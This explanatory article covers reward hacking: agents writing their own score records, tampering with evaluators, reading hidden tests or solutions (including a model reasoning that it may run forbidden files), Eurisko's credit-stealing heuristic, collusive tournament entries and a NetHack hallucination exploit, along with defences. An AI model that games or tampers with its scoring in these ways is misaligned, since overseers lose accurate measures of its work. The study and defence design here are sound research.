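# Reward hacking through data the agent can write: how scoring rules in games and tasks are exploited, and how to design them to resist it

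## What a scoring rule reads, and who can write it

Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. It occurs in programs that play games, write software, control robots or run experiments, wherever an automatic measurement replaces a person's judgement. In one especially direct version, the program can write some of the data used to calculate its own score, much as a pupil who fills in the class register can record perfect attendance without coming to school.

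The agent is the program being measured. It may be a few lines of code, a learned policy or a large language model, and it acts in an environment such as a game, a simulator or a folder on a computer. A scoring rule turns records of what happened into points, and the scorer is the code that runs the rule. When an agent learns from its points, researchers call the points reward. Reinforcement learning is the method of learning from reward by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The robot learns a policy, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines as a mapping from everything the agent has done and observed so far to the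 probabilities of its next action.

In training, the score changes the agent by making behaviour that earned points more likely. In evaluation, people use the score to measure how good the agent is, without changing the agent. A flaw in the scoring rule therefore teaches the agent bad behaviour in training and makes the measurement wrong in evaluation. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "reward hacking" only for training and "cheating" for evaluations. Many researchers use "reward hacking" for both, and the mechanism is the same.

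### Two scores, one of them out of reach

Let s be the true state of the world at the end of an episode (one run of the task), and let g(s) be the score the designer would give if they could see all of s. The scorer has only a record d, such as a log, a test result or a number on a screen, from which it computes f(d).

Normally some recording process h produces the record, so that d = h(s), and a careful designer picks f to make f(h(s)) close to g(s). The two scores agree only while d tracks s. If the agent can set d directly, h no longer determines d. The best available score is the largest value of f over all the records the agent can write, and this value doesn't depend on s. Rewriting f doesn't help much, because a new formula only changes which false record scores highest.

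Data are agent-writable if the agent can set or change them by means other than doing the task. Independently recorded data come from a component that the agent cannot alter, such as a game server's event log.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used this two-score structure well before language models could edit files. It presents a set of tiny test worlds, each with a reward function R that the agent receives and a performance function R\* that it never sees. The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms, which became quite good at collecting R but did badly on R\* in the worlds where the two functions differ.

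*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines a corruption function C_s, which maps the true reward r in state s to the reward the agent observes, C_s(r). In the paper's example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C_s returns the maximum reward of 1 whatever r is.

They then asked what an agent can achieve if the corruption function C could be anything. They measured this by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than an ideal agent that knew from the start which world it was in. Every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with one in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and C changes to compensate, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. The true rewards in the two worlds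 add up to a constant, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. The robot could leave the shower to bake cakes, but it can't rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

Avoiding this problem requires an assumption about which parts of the record are sound. Everitt and colleagues assume limits to corruption in all their positive results. The designers may have secured some states against it, and only a limited number of the others can be corrupt. They also show that even with these limits, agents that reason about possible corruption in the standard Bayesian way can still end up with nearly maximal regret.

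### A courier that keeps its own log

Take a simulated courier that earns 10 points per delivery. The scorer counts the entries in a log, and the courier writes the log.

In an hour of honest work, the courier makes 4 deliveries, writes 4 entries and scores 40 points. If an entry takes two seconds to write, a courier that stays in the depot and only writes entries can add 1,800 in an hour. It would score 18,000 points, as much as in 450 hours of honest work.

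Alternatively, each recipient's door can record the arrival of a parcel in a log that the courier cannot write to.

| How the courier spends the hour | Parcels delivered | Points from its own log | Points from the doors' log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Half delivering, half writing false entries | 2 | 9,020 | 20 |
| Writing false entries | 0 | 18,000 | 0 |

Each minute the courier moves from delivering to writing gains about 299 points with the courier's own log, but loses two thirds of a point with the doors' log. Both columns use the same formula, ten times the number of entries, and differ only in whether the courier or the doors record the entries.

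Capping the number of deliveries the formula counts would not remove the incentive to write false entries. If the formula ignores everything beyond 6 deliveries an hour as implausible, the courier can write 6 false entries in twelve seconds and score 60 points, compared with 40 for an honest hour. With a limit of 4, false entries score the same 40 points as honest work but take less than a minute.

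The courier example is easy for the designer in one respect, because there are doors to check. Usually an agent has to write something for there to be anything to score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes the common arrangement for language-model agents: the agent works in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with a command line and Python, and it writes files that a separate program parses and scores. Exploits there begin when the agent comes across a parser, a metadata file or a benchmark script while doing its task. Since designers can't ban agent-written files, they need to distinguish the work from claims about the work. An agent asked for a program has to write the program, but a file stating that the program passed its tests is a claim, like the courier's log entry.

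### Gaming, tampering and false input

Leike and colleagues (2018) divide reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

The 2017 gridworlds include a clear case of gaming. A boat is meant to sail clockwise round a track, and it gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction. Stepping back and forth on one tile earns as many points as completing laps. Every point comes from a real event, but the rule rewards the wrong thing. The courier could exploit the doors' log in the same way if the doors count arrivals without checking which parcel arrived. Carrying one parcel in and out of one door every 30 seconds would produce 120 true entries in an hour and earn 1,200 points.

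So sound records don't end gaming, and there is a general reason to expect that nothing simple will. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in score unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true score. They show that, across all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

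In the simplest form of tampering, the courier opens the scorer's code and changes the reward for each delivery from 10 points to 10,000. Four real deliveries then earn 40,000 points instead of 40.

The false log entry looks like gaming because the formula is unchanged and the scorer runs as written, but it also looks like tampering because the number going into the formula is fabricated. Researchers have classified such cases both ways. One gridworld rewards an agent for the number of tomato plants that appear watered, and the agent can make them all appear watered by putting a bucket over its head. Leike and colleagues classified this as reward gaming in 2017. A year later, a paper with several of the same authors listed the observation used to compute the reward among the things an agent can tamper with, along with the code and the machine register that holds the result.

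Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, named this case RF-input tampering ("RF" for reward function) and used causal diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to do it. One of their examples is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. Their test is whether the agent has changed the relationship between the facts that matter to the task and what the reward function receives, beyond the range the designer intended. A robot can turn its head and change what its camera shows without failing this test, but taping a picture of a diamond to the lens counts as tampering. They also call RF-input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", so the paper doesn't fully separate the two categories.

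The split itself is still in use. *RH-Detect* (2026), which merges eleven datasets of reward hacking, uses "reward tampering" only for changes to the mechanism, such as replacing a checking function with one that always passes. It uses "evaluation gaming" for output that passes an automatic check without genuinely solving the task. A false log entry would probably count as evaluation gaming.

Whether false input is called gaming or tampering matters less than how to fix it. According to the 2018 paper, gaming calls for a more accurate reward function, while tampering may call for protecting the software, hardware and feedback behind it. None of the patches to the formula stopped the courier's false entries, but they stopped once somebody else kept the log. For practical purposes, then, false input is a form of tampering. It also fits the 2018 definition of tampering, which counts the inputs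 as part of the process that produces the reward.

False input is also easier to recognise than gaming, at least in principle, because it misreports a fact that reviewers can't reasonably dispute, such as whether the parcel arrived. With gaming, reviewers can disagree about whether an odd strategy is cheating or brilliant. Leike and colleagues point out that loopholes are hard to tell apart from welcome inventions like move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended.

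### Writing a record and reading an answer

An agent can also score without doing the work by finding the answer and copying it. People often discuss copying together with false records, and in both cases the score no longer measures skill. But unlike the false log, the record of a copied answer is accurate, because the answer is correct. It just doesn't show that the agent can solve the problem itself.

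*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) distinguishes "solution contamination" from "grader gaming" in the logs of CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, agents succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and by commenting out the checks inside tests in 0.2%. On an internal security benchmark, 4.8% of logs contained a success in which the agent crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. All of these figures are lower bounds. The agents that crashed the server got credit for something that really happened, not for a false record. Of the three exploits, only disabling the checks resembles the courier's log.

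Copying is fairly common in other tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) leaves solutions and held-out tests where an agent can find them. Under one class of prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol read the tests in 14 of 88 runs, and in 6 of those it also read the hidden solution. When the prompt told it not to read the folder, it read neither in 88 runs. GLM-5.2, given the same prohibition, reasoned in one run that it was forbidden to read the files but not to run them.

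A low rate of one of these behaviors doesn't guarantee a low rate of another. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted several ways to cheat in text games and ran twelve models. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the hidden solution file in 56.3% of its runs (three games each) and never edited the file that fed text to its opponent. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the solution file in 7.2% of its runs and edited the opponent's file in 31.4%. The games differed, though, and tampering with an opponent isn't the same as tampering with a scorer.

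The best evidence for keeping reading and writing apart comes from defences. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave agents three machine-learning tasks in a workspace that also held the evaluation code and the test data. They compared the score that the agent's workspace reported with a reference score, and they ran scripted attacks of both kinds, 120 episodes per condition for each of two language models:

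| Protection | Altering the evaluator succeeds | Reading test data succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Score computed by outside code | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each defence stopped one attack and had no effect on the other. When the agents ran without an attack script, under a prompt that asked only for a better metric, they tried to change the evaluation in half of the episodes and never touched the test data. The models were small and the tasks few, so half is not a rate to expect elsewhere. The finding that each defence stops only one attack is more reliable, because it follows from how the two attacks work.

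### No intent required

As technical terms, "hacking", "cheating" and "false entry" imply no blame, though they sound like accusations. Dharna and colleagues write that game-playing agents that piled up points and ignored the goal "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". Leike and colleagues ask how the agent in the tomato world could tell that the bucket is a trick and not an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. An agent that learns from reward alone has no way to know, because the two look alike in the reward data.

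The process also doesn't need anything like a plan. Suppose someone generates a thousand courier programs at random, runs each for an hour, keeps the ten with the most points, copies them with small random changes, and repeats. Eventually, one of those changes will put the line that writes a log entry inside a loop. That program will score hundreds of times more than any program that logs only real deliveries, and its copies will fill the next generation. The search does this without representing parcels, lies or a designer. Researchers in evolutionary computation, who breed programs in roughly this way, shared such stories informally for years before Joel Lehman and colleagues collected them in 2020.

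NIST defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, not the model's, because a score that doesn't measure what the evaluator meant to measure is a bad score, whatever happened inside the model. It treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue. That issue matters for language models because they can read a prohibition. When Roth and colleagues used prompts that explicitly forbade hacking, hacking rates fell for all five models they tested this way, though not to zero.

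## Scores that depend on a name: Eurisko's credit field and a tournament entered under many names

Some scoring rules depend on who did something as well as on what happened. A prize for a discovery has to go to whoever made it, and a tournament needs a list of players. If an agent can put its own name on someone else's work, or enter under as many names as it likes, it can raise its score without falsifying anything else on the record.

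An early case comes from Eurisko, a program designed to do research. Lenat conceived it in 1976, developed it at Stanford University, and described it in *EURISKO* (1983). The program started with hand-written concepts from a field such as number theory or circuit design, experimented with them, and kept whatever looked interesting. Heuristics guided the experiments. Each was a rule of thumb with a condition and an action, such as "if a concept has no known examples, look for some".

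Eurisko's predecessor, AM, had a fixed set of heuristics. It started with set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. Johnson (1984), who interviewed Lenat, reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that after AM's first 200 discoveries, the share of good ideas among its new concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. To fix this, Lenat let heuristics work on other heuristics, so that the program could write new rules as it ran. This gave the rules access to the program itself, including the parts that kept score.

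### Units, slots and Worth

Eurisko stored everything it knew in units. A unit is a named record with labelled fields, which Lenat called slots. Concepts were units, and so were conjectures and heuristics. These are four of the slots in the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game that Eurisko learned to play:

| Slot | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Worth | 100, down from 500 | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
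| MyWorth | 400, down from 500 | How useful this unit has been to Eurisko |
| MyCreator | DLenat | The person or heuristic that made the unit |
| MyTimeOfCreation | 4 June 1981, 16:19 | When that happened |

The prefix "My" marks facts about the unit as a piece of software. The gun's Worth fell because ships carrying it kept losing simulated battles, while its MyWorth fell because Eurisko spent time looking for analogies between the gun and other weapons and found little. Both scales run from 0 to 1000.

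Lenat intended the creator slot to let heuristics look for patterns in, for example, everything one person had typed in or everything one new rule had produced. At the start, all the creator slots held Lenat's name. As Eurisko ran, more and more held the names of heuristics.

Lenat's paper gives no formula for how credit raised a heuristic's Worth, but a log that Lenat (1981) saved from a run on 20 March that year shows part of how credit was assigned. Each task in the log has a priority and a tag such as "CreditTo H7", which names the heuristic that proposed it. One heuristic, H1, looks for actions that occasionally work well but mostly produce rubbish, and proposes more specialised versions of them. When H1 adds a task to the queue, its own code writes "H1" in the credit tag. So the heuristics filled in the credit field themselves, and nothing in that step checked what they wrote.

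A high Worth then brought further advantages. H1's code sets the priority of a new task to the average of H1's Worth and the Worth of the concept involved. For a concept with a Worth of 500, a rule with a Worth of 700 gives its task a priority of 600, and a rule with a Worth of 999 gives it a priority of about 750. The starting Worth of a conjecture that H1 makes also depends partly on H1's Worth. When several rules applied to a task, Eurisko preferred the one with the highest Worth, other things being equal.

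Eurisko also used the credit field to assign blame, so the name in that field could decide which rules survived. Another heuristic in the log, with the short description "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage", looks up the creditors of newly made units, picks out those whose products have led nowhere, and deletes any whose Worth has dropped to 175 or below.

In the log, H1's Worth rose from 705 at task 143 to 707 at task 151 and 713 at task 200, while tasks credited to H1 and its variants kept producing new units. The increase probably came from accumulating credit, though other adjustments could have contributed.

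### The heuristic that signed other rules' discoveries

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote for itself, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but when they read the rule they couldn't see what was so good about it. They watched it run and found that whenever a new conjecture had a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

For example, suppose ten working heuristics each make two valuable conjectures a day, and every listed discoverer gets one point per conjecture. Each heuristic earns 2 points a day. A rule that makes no conjectures of its own but adds its name to all of theirs earns 20, as much as the ten heuristics combined. Its lead over each heuristic grows as more working heuristics are added to the program.

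The conjectures were real and their Worth may have been quite accurate. The only false item was one name in a list. H59's false entry was subtler than the courier's invented deliveries, because checking the discoveries themselves would have revealed nothing wrong.

Johnson wrote that the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots, whereas Lenat mentions conjectures and "discoverers" without naming a slot. In both versions, the heuristic finds something that has already scored well and adds its name to get a share of the credit.

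Lenat doesn't explain how H59 arose, but the 1981 log makes an accidental origin plausible. By task 217 of that run, Eurisko had made 42 altered copies of H1, choosing at random which slot to change. Many of the changes were pointless, such as deleting a few words from the rule's English description, but some replaced one heuristic's name with another's in the code that assigned credit or computed Worth. One copy, H1-2, still had H1's name in its credit instruction, and H1 apparently got the credit for a task that H1-2 had proposed.

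Unlike H59, which gained credit, the copy lost credit through that error, so nothing favoured it. A change that put a rule's own name on other rules' successes would raise that rule's Worth, and so its chance of running again. The program could keep such a rule without any representation of cheating, just as the random search over courier programs could.

Lenat found it "particularly difficult to prevent this generic type of finessing". The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard he added. If he had written a rule that removed a heuristic's name from the list unless that heuristic had taken part in the discovery, other rules could have edited the new rule, lowered its Worth or deleted it. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

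He doesn't list what the protected code contained. Protecting only the calculation of Worth would not have been enough, because H59 never needed to change it. The protected code also had to include either the writing of names or a check on them. For example, the part of the system that runs a heuristic could attach the name, as a game server can attach the names of its players.

The protection went against Eurisko's design. Lenat had deliberately stored even the main control loop as units so that the program could improve it. He reports that Eurisko's changes to its own control code had always caused bugs, so closing off a small part of the code may not have held the program back much. In a system that did improve by rewriting itself, the designer would have to decide more carefully what to protect.

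Another bug from the same period involved a record of who had made what. During what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko came up with the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to eliminate, which ended the problem. H59 would not have been eliminated this way, because its Worth protected it.

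Eurisko is better known for winning a national tournament of the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron in 1981 and 1982, partly by finding loopholes in the rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough for the ship to fight as before.

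Here the crew really numbered 101 and the referee applied the rule correctly, so this is gaming without a false record. The organisers then changed the rules. Among other changes, they banned repairs to damaged ships, because repairs had made one of Eurisko's designs valuable. Eurisko found different loopholes in the new rules and won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to discontinue the tournament if he entered and won a third time. Eurisko did not have to alter the referee's records to use these loopholes, and protected code would not have closed them.

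### What the recovered code can confirm

For decades, outsiders could not check any of this. Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself and later said that he had no copy. In November 2023, a programmer using the name White_Flame followed some file names in Lenat's thesis to an archive of old Stanford computer files, which included AM, Eurisko and material for the Traveller game. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) reports that the files were password-protected until Lenat died, in August 2023 according to LessWrong.

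Another user soon got Eurisko running "with almost no changes". seveno4's repository, *EURISKO*, has instructions for compiling and starting it under Medley Interlisp, a version of the Lisp environment that runs on current machines. So anyone willing to read dense, often uncommented Lisp can examine how the program handled its rules.

The recovered files support the background to Lenat's account. Among them, the March 1981 log confirms that heuristics wrote names into credit tags, that other code used those names to decide what to delete, and that Eurisko altered such code at random. H59 itself is harder to confirm. The story rests on Lenat's paper and Johnson's article, which aren't independent because Johnson interviewed Lenat.

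Running the program again may not settle it either. A new run would make different random choices, and Lenat would not be there to guide it. He went through the results about every twelve hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He also ran Eurisko on Xerox machines, so the Stanford files may not include the version that produced H59. If a new run produced a similar rule, that would be good evidence that the account is right, but failure to produce one would be only weak evidence against it.

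There is no particular reason to doubt Lenat's account. He reported the episode as a bug, in a paper that otherwise promoted the program's successes, and the recovered code makes it easy to believe. But the account is still one researcher's recollection of one rule, without a listing of the rule or a log of the run, and people should cite it as that.

### Sixty entries, three winners

H59 put one name on many records. A tournament team can do roughly the reverse and put many names on one effort.

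In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect, each without knowing the other's choice for that round. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points for the round. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a tournament in which every program played every other for 200 rounds. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

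Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised a new version of the tournament in 2004 and allowed multiple entries. A team at the University of Southampton led by Nicholas Jennings submitted 60 of the 223 programs. Each Southampton program began a game with a fixed sequence of five to ten moves. If the opponent answered with the agreed sequence, the two programs identified each other as teammates, and one of them, the helper, cooperated for the rest of the game while the other defected. Against other teams' programs, the helpers defected to keep the opponent's score down. Southampton took the first three places, and many of its other entries finished at the bottom.

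This scheme shows how much an entrant can gain by using many names when the scoring rule counts each name as a separate competitor. People designed the scheme, so it isn't evidence that learning systems discover collusion.

Leaving out the opening moves, the scores over 200 rounds are:

| Game | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs that always cooperate | 600 | 600 |
| Favoured program against its helper | 1,000 | 0 |
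| Tit for Tat against a helper that always defects | 199 | 204 |

Each helper gives the favoured program 400 points more than an opponent that cooperates throughout. It gives Tit for Tat only 199 points, because Tit for Tat loses the first round and gets 1 point in each of the other 199. So each helper puts the favoured program 801 points further ahead of Tit for Tat. In Axelrod's first tournament, the winner beat the runner-up by about 4 points per game over 15 games, or roughly 60 points in all, so one helper would have been more than enough to reverse the result.

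With 57 helpers all serving the same program, the gain over mutual cooperation is 22,800 points. Skilled play could not make up this difference, because a program that cooperates with cooperators already gets 600 points from each of them and can't make an independent opponent score zero 200 times in a row.

The team as a whole loses points by doing this. The helper gives up 600 points and the favoured program gains only 400, so the pair ends with 1,000 points where two cooperators would have 1,200. If the organisers had ranked teams by the average score of their entries, the helpers would have lowered their team's ranking. The scheme works because the prize goes to the highest single entry, so having 57 programs at the bottom of the table doesn't hurt a team that has three others at the top.

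The opening sequence works as a password, and its length involves a trade-off. An outsider that chooses its moves by tossing a coin will match a five-move sequence once in 32 games on average. Against 163 such outsiders, a helper would wrongly recognise about five and give each about 800 points, since a coin-tosser gets 3 or 5 points a round from a partner that always cooperates. With ten moves, the chance of a match falls to one in 1,024, and most helpers would never make the mistake.

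However, the longer password lowers the favoured program's score. While both programs play the same opening, the favoured one gets 3 or 1 points per round instead of 5, so it loses between 20 and 40 points over ten moves. It still gets at least 960 from the game. Real entries don't play at random, so a team also has to choose a sequence that ordinary strategies are unlikely to produce.

Some versions of the contest added noise, which occasionally reversed a program's chosen move. A single reversed move could stop two partners from recognising each other. In *Coordinating Team Players within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament* (2007), Alex Rogers and colleagues at Southampton pointed out that this is the standard problem of sending a message over an unreliable line. They solved it with error-correcting codes, which add enough redundancy for the receiver to identify the message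 even when some of it arrives wrong.

Whether this was cheating is debatable. The rules allowed it, and the scorer correctly added up the points from real moves. The Southampton researchers were studying how programs can coordinate, and they had found a good way to do it. But the ranking was misleading for anyone who wanted to learn which strategy does best against a varied population of independent strategies, because more than a quarter of the entries were there to lose to three particular ones.

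In 2005 the organisers included a contest limited to one entry per person. This rule prevents the easiest form of the attack, but two friends can still agree on an opening sequence, and the organisers can enforce the rule only if they know which entries come from the same person. Computer scientists and economists have worked out fairly precisely what a designer can and can't achieve without knowing this.

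### What a designer can do when names are cheap

John Douceur of Microsoft Research studied the problem for computer networks in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), named after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. In his model, machines can identify one another only through messages, no central authority vouches for any of them, and some are dishonest. The goal is for each honest machine to accept each real participant once.

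Without an authority to vouch for identities, about the only direct test is for the honest machine to make each claimed identity do some work, such as solving a computing puzzle or storing or transmitting data. A machine posing as several participants then has to do the work several times. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to solve. A dishonest machine with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest one can therefore pass as ρ different participants, rounded down to a whole number, so one with 60 times the resources can pass as 60.

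Even this limit holds only if the honest machine tests all the identities at the same time. If it tests them one after another, a single dishonest machine can pass under one name, free its resources, and pass again under the next, for any number of names.

Douceur also considered vouching, where a machine accepts any newcomer recommended by q identities it has already accepted. If at least q machines are dishonest, or if the dishonest machines have enough combined resources to pass the direct test under enough names, they can vouch for any number of invented identities. He concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

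The 2004 tournament had a central authority, but that didn't help, because the organisers accepted 60 names from one team. The team could add a new name with a little typing. A trusted registrar solves the problem only if it checks that different names belong to different participants.

Another response is to choose rules under which inventing extra names gives no advantage. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara studied this for auctions in *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2004). They call an auction false-name-proof if a bidder can never do better than by bidding its true values under a single name, whatever the others do. Their model assumes that extra names are free and that the auctioneer can't tell which bids come from the same bidder.

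The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, the standard design for honest bidding, fails this test. It accepts the combination of bids with the highest total value and charges each winner the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. Nobody gains by lying about values if each bidder has only one name.

Suppose two items are for sale, and you and another bidder each want them only as a pair. The other bidder would pay 10 for the pair and it is worth 8 to you, so you lose if you bid honestly.

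Now suppose you enter under two names. You bid 8 for the first item alone under one name and 8 for the second item alone under the other. The two bids total 16, which beats 10, so they win.

To find the price for your first name, the auctioneer compares the value the other bidders get with and without it. Without it, the rival would win the pair, which the rival values at 10. With it, the others get 8, which is your second name's bid. Your first name pays the difference, 2, and your second name pays 2 by the same calculation. You pay 4 in total for a pair worth 8 to you, even though the rival values it more.

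Yokoo and colleagues proved that, in general, no combinatorial auction can be false-name-proof and always give the goods to those who value them most while also guaranteeing that honest bidders never lose money by taking part. They also found that the standard auction is safe from false names if, roughly, each extra bidder adds less to the total value as more bidders join. The example violates this condition, because your first bid of 8 adds nothing to a rival offer of 10, but your second brings the total to 16.

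Reputation systems are the closest parallel to Eurisko's credit field. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman represent users as points and each statement of trust as an arrow from one user to another, with a number for its strength. A reputation function computes every user's score from the whole diagram. The attacker can split into any number of fake users and draw any arrows between them, but can't create new arrows from honest users.

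Their first result is that no symmetric function can resist fake identities, apart from trivial ones that don't distinguish between users. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of arrows and not on who the users are. An attacker can build a complete copy of the network out of fake users. The copy has the same pattern of arrows as the original, so the fake counterpart of the most trusted user has the same score as the real one. The attacker then controls an identity tied for first place, even if they started near the bottom.

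Some functions do resist the attack if they start from a user known to be honest. One such function multiplies the trust values, each between 0 and 1, along every chain of arrows from that user to you, and your reputation is the highest product. If the trusted user gives Ann 0.9, Ann gives you 0.8, and no other chain has a higher product, your reputation is 0.72. Any chain to one of your fake identities has to include an arrow from an honest user to you, and further steps can't raise the product, so none of your fakes can exceed 0.72. You also can't lower the reputation of users who rank above you, because their best chains can't run through you.

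Adding up trust over many chains is less robust. In a maximum-flow score, each arrow is a pipe with a limited capacity, and your reputation is the most that can flow to you from the trusted user. Suppose the pipes from the trusted user to you and from you to Ben each have capacity 2, and a direct pipe from the trusted user to Ben has capacity 1. You score 2 and Ben scores 3.

If you split into two unconnected identities, one holding the incoming pipe and the other the outgoing pipe, Ben's score drops to 1. Your own score can't rise above 2, but you now rank ahead of him. Cheng and Friedman therefore distinguish between functions that stop you from raising your score and those that also stop you from improving your rank, which is what matters in a tournament.

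All of these guarantees assume that the attacker can't forge statements from honest users. H59 forged them by writing its name on the records of good conjectures, each of which acted as a recommendation for every rule named on it. H59 needed only one name, so a reputation function that resists any number of fake identities would still have given it the credit.

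## Games that score what is displayed: NetHack and Minecraft

A computer game stores its state internally and displays it to the player. The display normally matches the state, so a scorer can use either. But some games deliberately display something false, and others do it because of a bug. If the scorer uses the display, an agent that can trigger a false one can earn points for something that never happened, even without the direct access to records that Eurisko's heuristics had.

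### The hallucinated Oracle

NetHack, first released in 1987, is a game drawn in letters and symbols in which the player descends through a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters. To win, the player must bring an amulet from the bottom back to the surface. Winning is too rare to be a useful reward for a learning agent, so researchers train agents on easier goals. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which turned the game into a standard test for reinforcement learning, includes one called the Oracle task. The Oracle is a character that the game places at random between levels five and nine. An agent gets one large reward for reaching it and nothing otherwise.

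The code checks the squares around the agent and records success if one of them shows the Oracle's symbol. In the notation of the first section, the relevant part of the true state s is which creature stands next to the agent, the record d is the symbol on the screen, and the recording process h is the routine that draws it. In normal play, that routine draws the Oracle's symbol only for the Oracle.

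Until 2023, no method had made meaningful progress on this task without recordings of human play. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) then reported a success rate of about 30%. Dharna and colleagues, who cite a 2024 version of the paper, give the rate as 40%.

Motif gives the agent a second reward, for apparent progress. NetHack often displays a short message such as "You find a hidden door." The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which one suggested better play. They then trained a small network on these preferences to score each message. The agent's reward was a weighted sum of this score and the reward for reaching the Oracle.

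The success rate suggested that the agent could survive a long descent. When the researchers looked at how it played, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

1. Stay alive on the first level, for thousands of turns if necessary, until a monster called a yellow mold turns up.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which contains a hallucinogen. While the effect lasts, the game draws every monster as some other, randomly chosen monster, and chooses again each turn.
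3. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks.
4. Wait until the game happens to draw that monster as the Oracle. The checking code finds the symbol and declares success.

The agent can't choose which monster the game displays, so it has to wait for an Oracle to appear by chance. If the game picks evenly among 400 monsters and one monster is next to the agent, the chance of seeing an Oracle is 1 in 400 each turn, or about 22% over 100 turns and 53% over 300. The agent can't kill the monster while it waits, because the game would then have no monster to display as an Oracle.

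Klissarov and colleagues then made a version of the task called "oracle-sober", in which the agent succeeds only if it also isn't hallucinating. Motif's agent still solved this version some of the time, though less often than before. So the agent could learn at least some of the intended task, and had learned the trick because it was easier.

The extra condition closes this loophole, but the rule still reads the screen. A third option would be to ask the game engine which creature is standing there:

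| What is next to the agent | Original rule | Sober rule | Rule that asks the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Oracle, agent sober | Success | Success | Success |
| The Oracle, agent hallucinating | Usually failure, because the game draws the Oracle as something else | Failure | Success |
| Another monster, drawn as the Oracle | Success | Failure | Failure |

The sober rule gives no credit to an agent that reaches the real Oracle while hallucinating. It would also fail if the game had some other way to make a creature look like the Oracle. A designer who uses the engine's own record doesn't need to list every way the screen can be wrong.

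Researchers have kept using the original task. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) included it "for completeness", with a warning that agents can solve it through reward hacking. A success rate on this task is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the researchers also report which level the agent was on when it succeeded.

### Why earlier agents missed it

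According to Dharna and colleagues, the Motif researchers suspected that the extra reward made their agent better at exploring, so it reached rare parts of the game that earlier agents never had. This seems right, because an agent that gets points only for the Oracle will almost never get any, either legitimately or through the trick, and so has nothing to learn from. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent this way, and it didn't find the trick.

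Motif's agent earned rewards for killing monsters and eating them, which are steps in the trick. The messages with the highest rewards include "You kill the newt!" and a question about whether to eat a sewer rat's corpse, so the agent probably practised these steps long before it saw an Oracle. The reward for a message also fell to an eighth the second time it appeared in an episode and to a twenty-seventh the third time, which encouraged the agent to try new things. The researchers didn't test how much either the rewards for these steps or the falling rewards contributed to the trick.

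Once the agent had found the Oracle's symbol by chance a few times, the reward would have been large enough to reinforce the behavior. The task earned 50 points, which the researchers multiplied by 10, while they multiplied the reward for messages by 0.1. One success therefore earned as much as 5,000 new messages that were each one standard deviation better than average.

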